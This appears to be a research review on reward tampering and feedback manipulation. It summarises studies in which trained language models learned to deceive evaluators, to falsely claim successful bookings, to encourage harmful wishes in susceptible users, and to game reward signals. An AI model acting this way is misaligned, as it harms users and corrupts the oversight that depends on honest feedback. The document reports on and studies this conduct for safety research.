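Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a similar principle for planning agents. An agent should use its current reward function to judge all possible futures, including those in which its reward function has changed. In the career example, the current reward function averages the banker and doctor rewards. Asking the mother is worth $(9+0)/2=4.5$ and asking the father is worth $(10+1)/2=5.5$, so the agent asks the father and avoids the pointless loss.

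Such an agent also has no incentive to learn a better reward. If asking the father lowered its reward by a tenth of a point and asking nobody left it unchanged, the agent would ask nobody. Engineers therefore have to drive the learning themselves, by choosing which pairs to label or by adding exploration bonuses.

The protection fails if the reward model is updated within the period over which the agent adds up its rewards. Armstrong and colleagues' agent runs for a single episode, so what it learns early determines how its later actions are rewarded. A household robot that never resets could have the same problem if its critic credited today's actions with tomorrow's rewards from an updated model. A chatbot trained on separate responses would not, unless something outside the ordinary training step selected policies for their later effects.

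### Training set-ups that reveal the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this kind of selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm, given unlimited training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise.

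One test for hidden incentives is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. The discount factor is 0, so only the current reward counts and the agent should always defect. If it cooperates, the training set-up has revealed an incentive to increase future rewards.

| Training set-up | Result |
|---|---|
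| REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method | almost always defected |
| Population-based training around REINFORCE | often cooperated, especially with many agents and frequent selection |
| A second REINFORCE loop around the first | cooperated only if the outer loop covered more than one step |
| Q-learning, with no outer loop | cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs |

Population-based training runs many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. An agent that cooperated earlier now collects higher rewards, so selection favours it even though its own learning algorithm ignores future rewards. Trial and error plus selection can therefore produce cooperation without any agent having to predict anything, which weakens the second of the four premises.

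The Q-learning result has another cause. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation can therefore look at least as good as defection, even though defecting gives 0.5 more immediate reward whatever the last move was.

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping as a remedy. It moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its investment. This brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and selection at every step.

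The remedy did not work well in their simulated news service, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it changed users' interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers built these user responses into the simulation, so it shows how the choice of training method can amplify them, but not how strong they are among real readers.

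In joint training, the risky step is selecting policies by results that span several reward updates. Suppose an engineer does 20 joint training runs and keeps the one with the most satisfied users at the end. This selects partly for policies that made users easier to satisfy. One round of selection has a weaker effect than repeated population-based training, but in the same direction. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal for an explicit outer loop, which would tune the reward function during learning with user feedback as the top-level goal.

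### Misleading the people who give feedback

A policy can also influence feedback within a single conversation, which can raise its reward even if the reward model is not updated afterward. It can mislead evaluators or change their preferences. A misled evaluator has a false belief, such as that a wrong answer is right, and would correct the rating if given better information. An evaluator whose preferences have changed would give the new rating even with full information.

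Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current policy held conversations of one or two turns, while other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The policy then trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. There was no separate reward model, but as in joint training, the policy's behaviour determined its next training data.

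| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapy chatbot | support for a harmful wish | to encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | hearing nothing about the error | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | a pleasant experience after trying it | to leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
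| Asking about politics | agreement | to agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had safety training and showed little of it except in the third situation. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

In the therapy conversations, the policy learned to target susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total, while it behaved well with everyone else. Their rarity gives them little protection if the policy can identify them. If encouraging a harmful wish gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else, a policy that cannot tell them apart loses an average of 0.96 points per user by encouraging everyone. A policy that can tell them apart gains an average of 0.02 points per user by encouraging only the susceptible ones, and its reward does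 not penalize this. The policy had access to descriptions of each user's character, but Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on the user being described as gullible.

Common safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking policy stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

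These experiments show what a policy can learn from this kind of feedback, but not how often real people give it. The researchers call the third situation unrealistic. They also tried optimising over up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the policies were not much more harmful than with one or two turns.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Two reward models graded the answers, one trained on judgements of such answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after reinforcement learning.

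| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests as reward | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The policies learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. Labels from such evaluators would be an unreliable source of outside feedback.

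*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. The re-examination found that the original code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the question examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. As a result, the policy usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour answers that sounded plausible.

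A rerun of the experiment used the general reward model, a newer language model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. Another run shortened the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but it cannot be the only reason the original policy hacked its reward.

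Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that optimising for user feedback has had this effect in real products. They doubt that the same happens with paid annotators, because an annotator usually judges a response to someone else's prompt, which gives the policy no information about the annotator to exploit.

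Users can also influence the policy. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users who could only rate responses made a model spread false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. A policy that persuades a few users could therefore change what it tells everyone, if the system trains on those users' ratings.

### When preferences themselves change

None of these experiments showed a lasting change in what real evaluators wanted. The third situation in Williams and colleagues' study came closest, because the policy persuaded simulated users to have an experience that improved their later ratings. But the researchers had written that reaction into the simulated users.

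The discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* includes an example of how such a change could affect a learned reward. An agent can ask a person whether to give them heroin, or give it without asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent learns a reward of 1 for asking and −1 for giving. If it gives the drug, it learns from the person's ecstasy a reward of 7 for asking and 5 for giving. Asking is better by 2 points under both rewards, but an agent that maximises the reward it ends up with gives the drug, because 5 is more than 1. An agent that follows its current reward has no such reason to give the drug, unless that reward already favours doing so.

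More accurate labels cannot solve this problem, because a person's labels may be accurate both before and after their preferences change. Suppose a reader values in-depth articles at 6 and sensational ones at 4. After a year of reading sensational articles, the same reader values in-depth articles at 2 and sensational ones at 9. A designer has to decide whether the original or the later preferences count.

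*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents the reward with a parameter $\theta$ that the agent's actions can change, so the same event can have a different value before and after the change. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for this setting. Each definition either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

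The question matters more for personalised systems, because they learn what influences each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such a system could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. This warning is an argument rather than an experimental result. Testing it would require comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not, because satisfied users would give the same ratings whether the system had met their preferences or changed them.

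People also change their minds in response to good arguments and new evidence, so holding everyone to their original preferences would not be a good solution either. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing an incentive to change preferences and rewarding a system for keeping them the same. A news recommender rewarded for keeping its readers' preferences the same could increase its reward by hiding an article that would have given them a good reason to change their minds.
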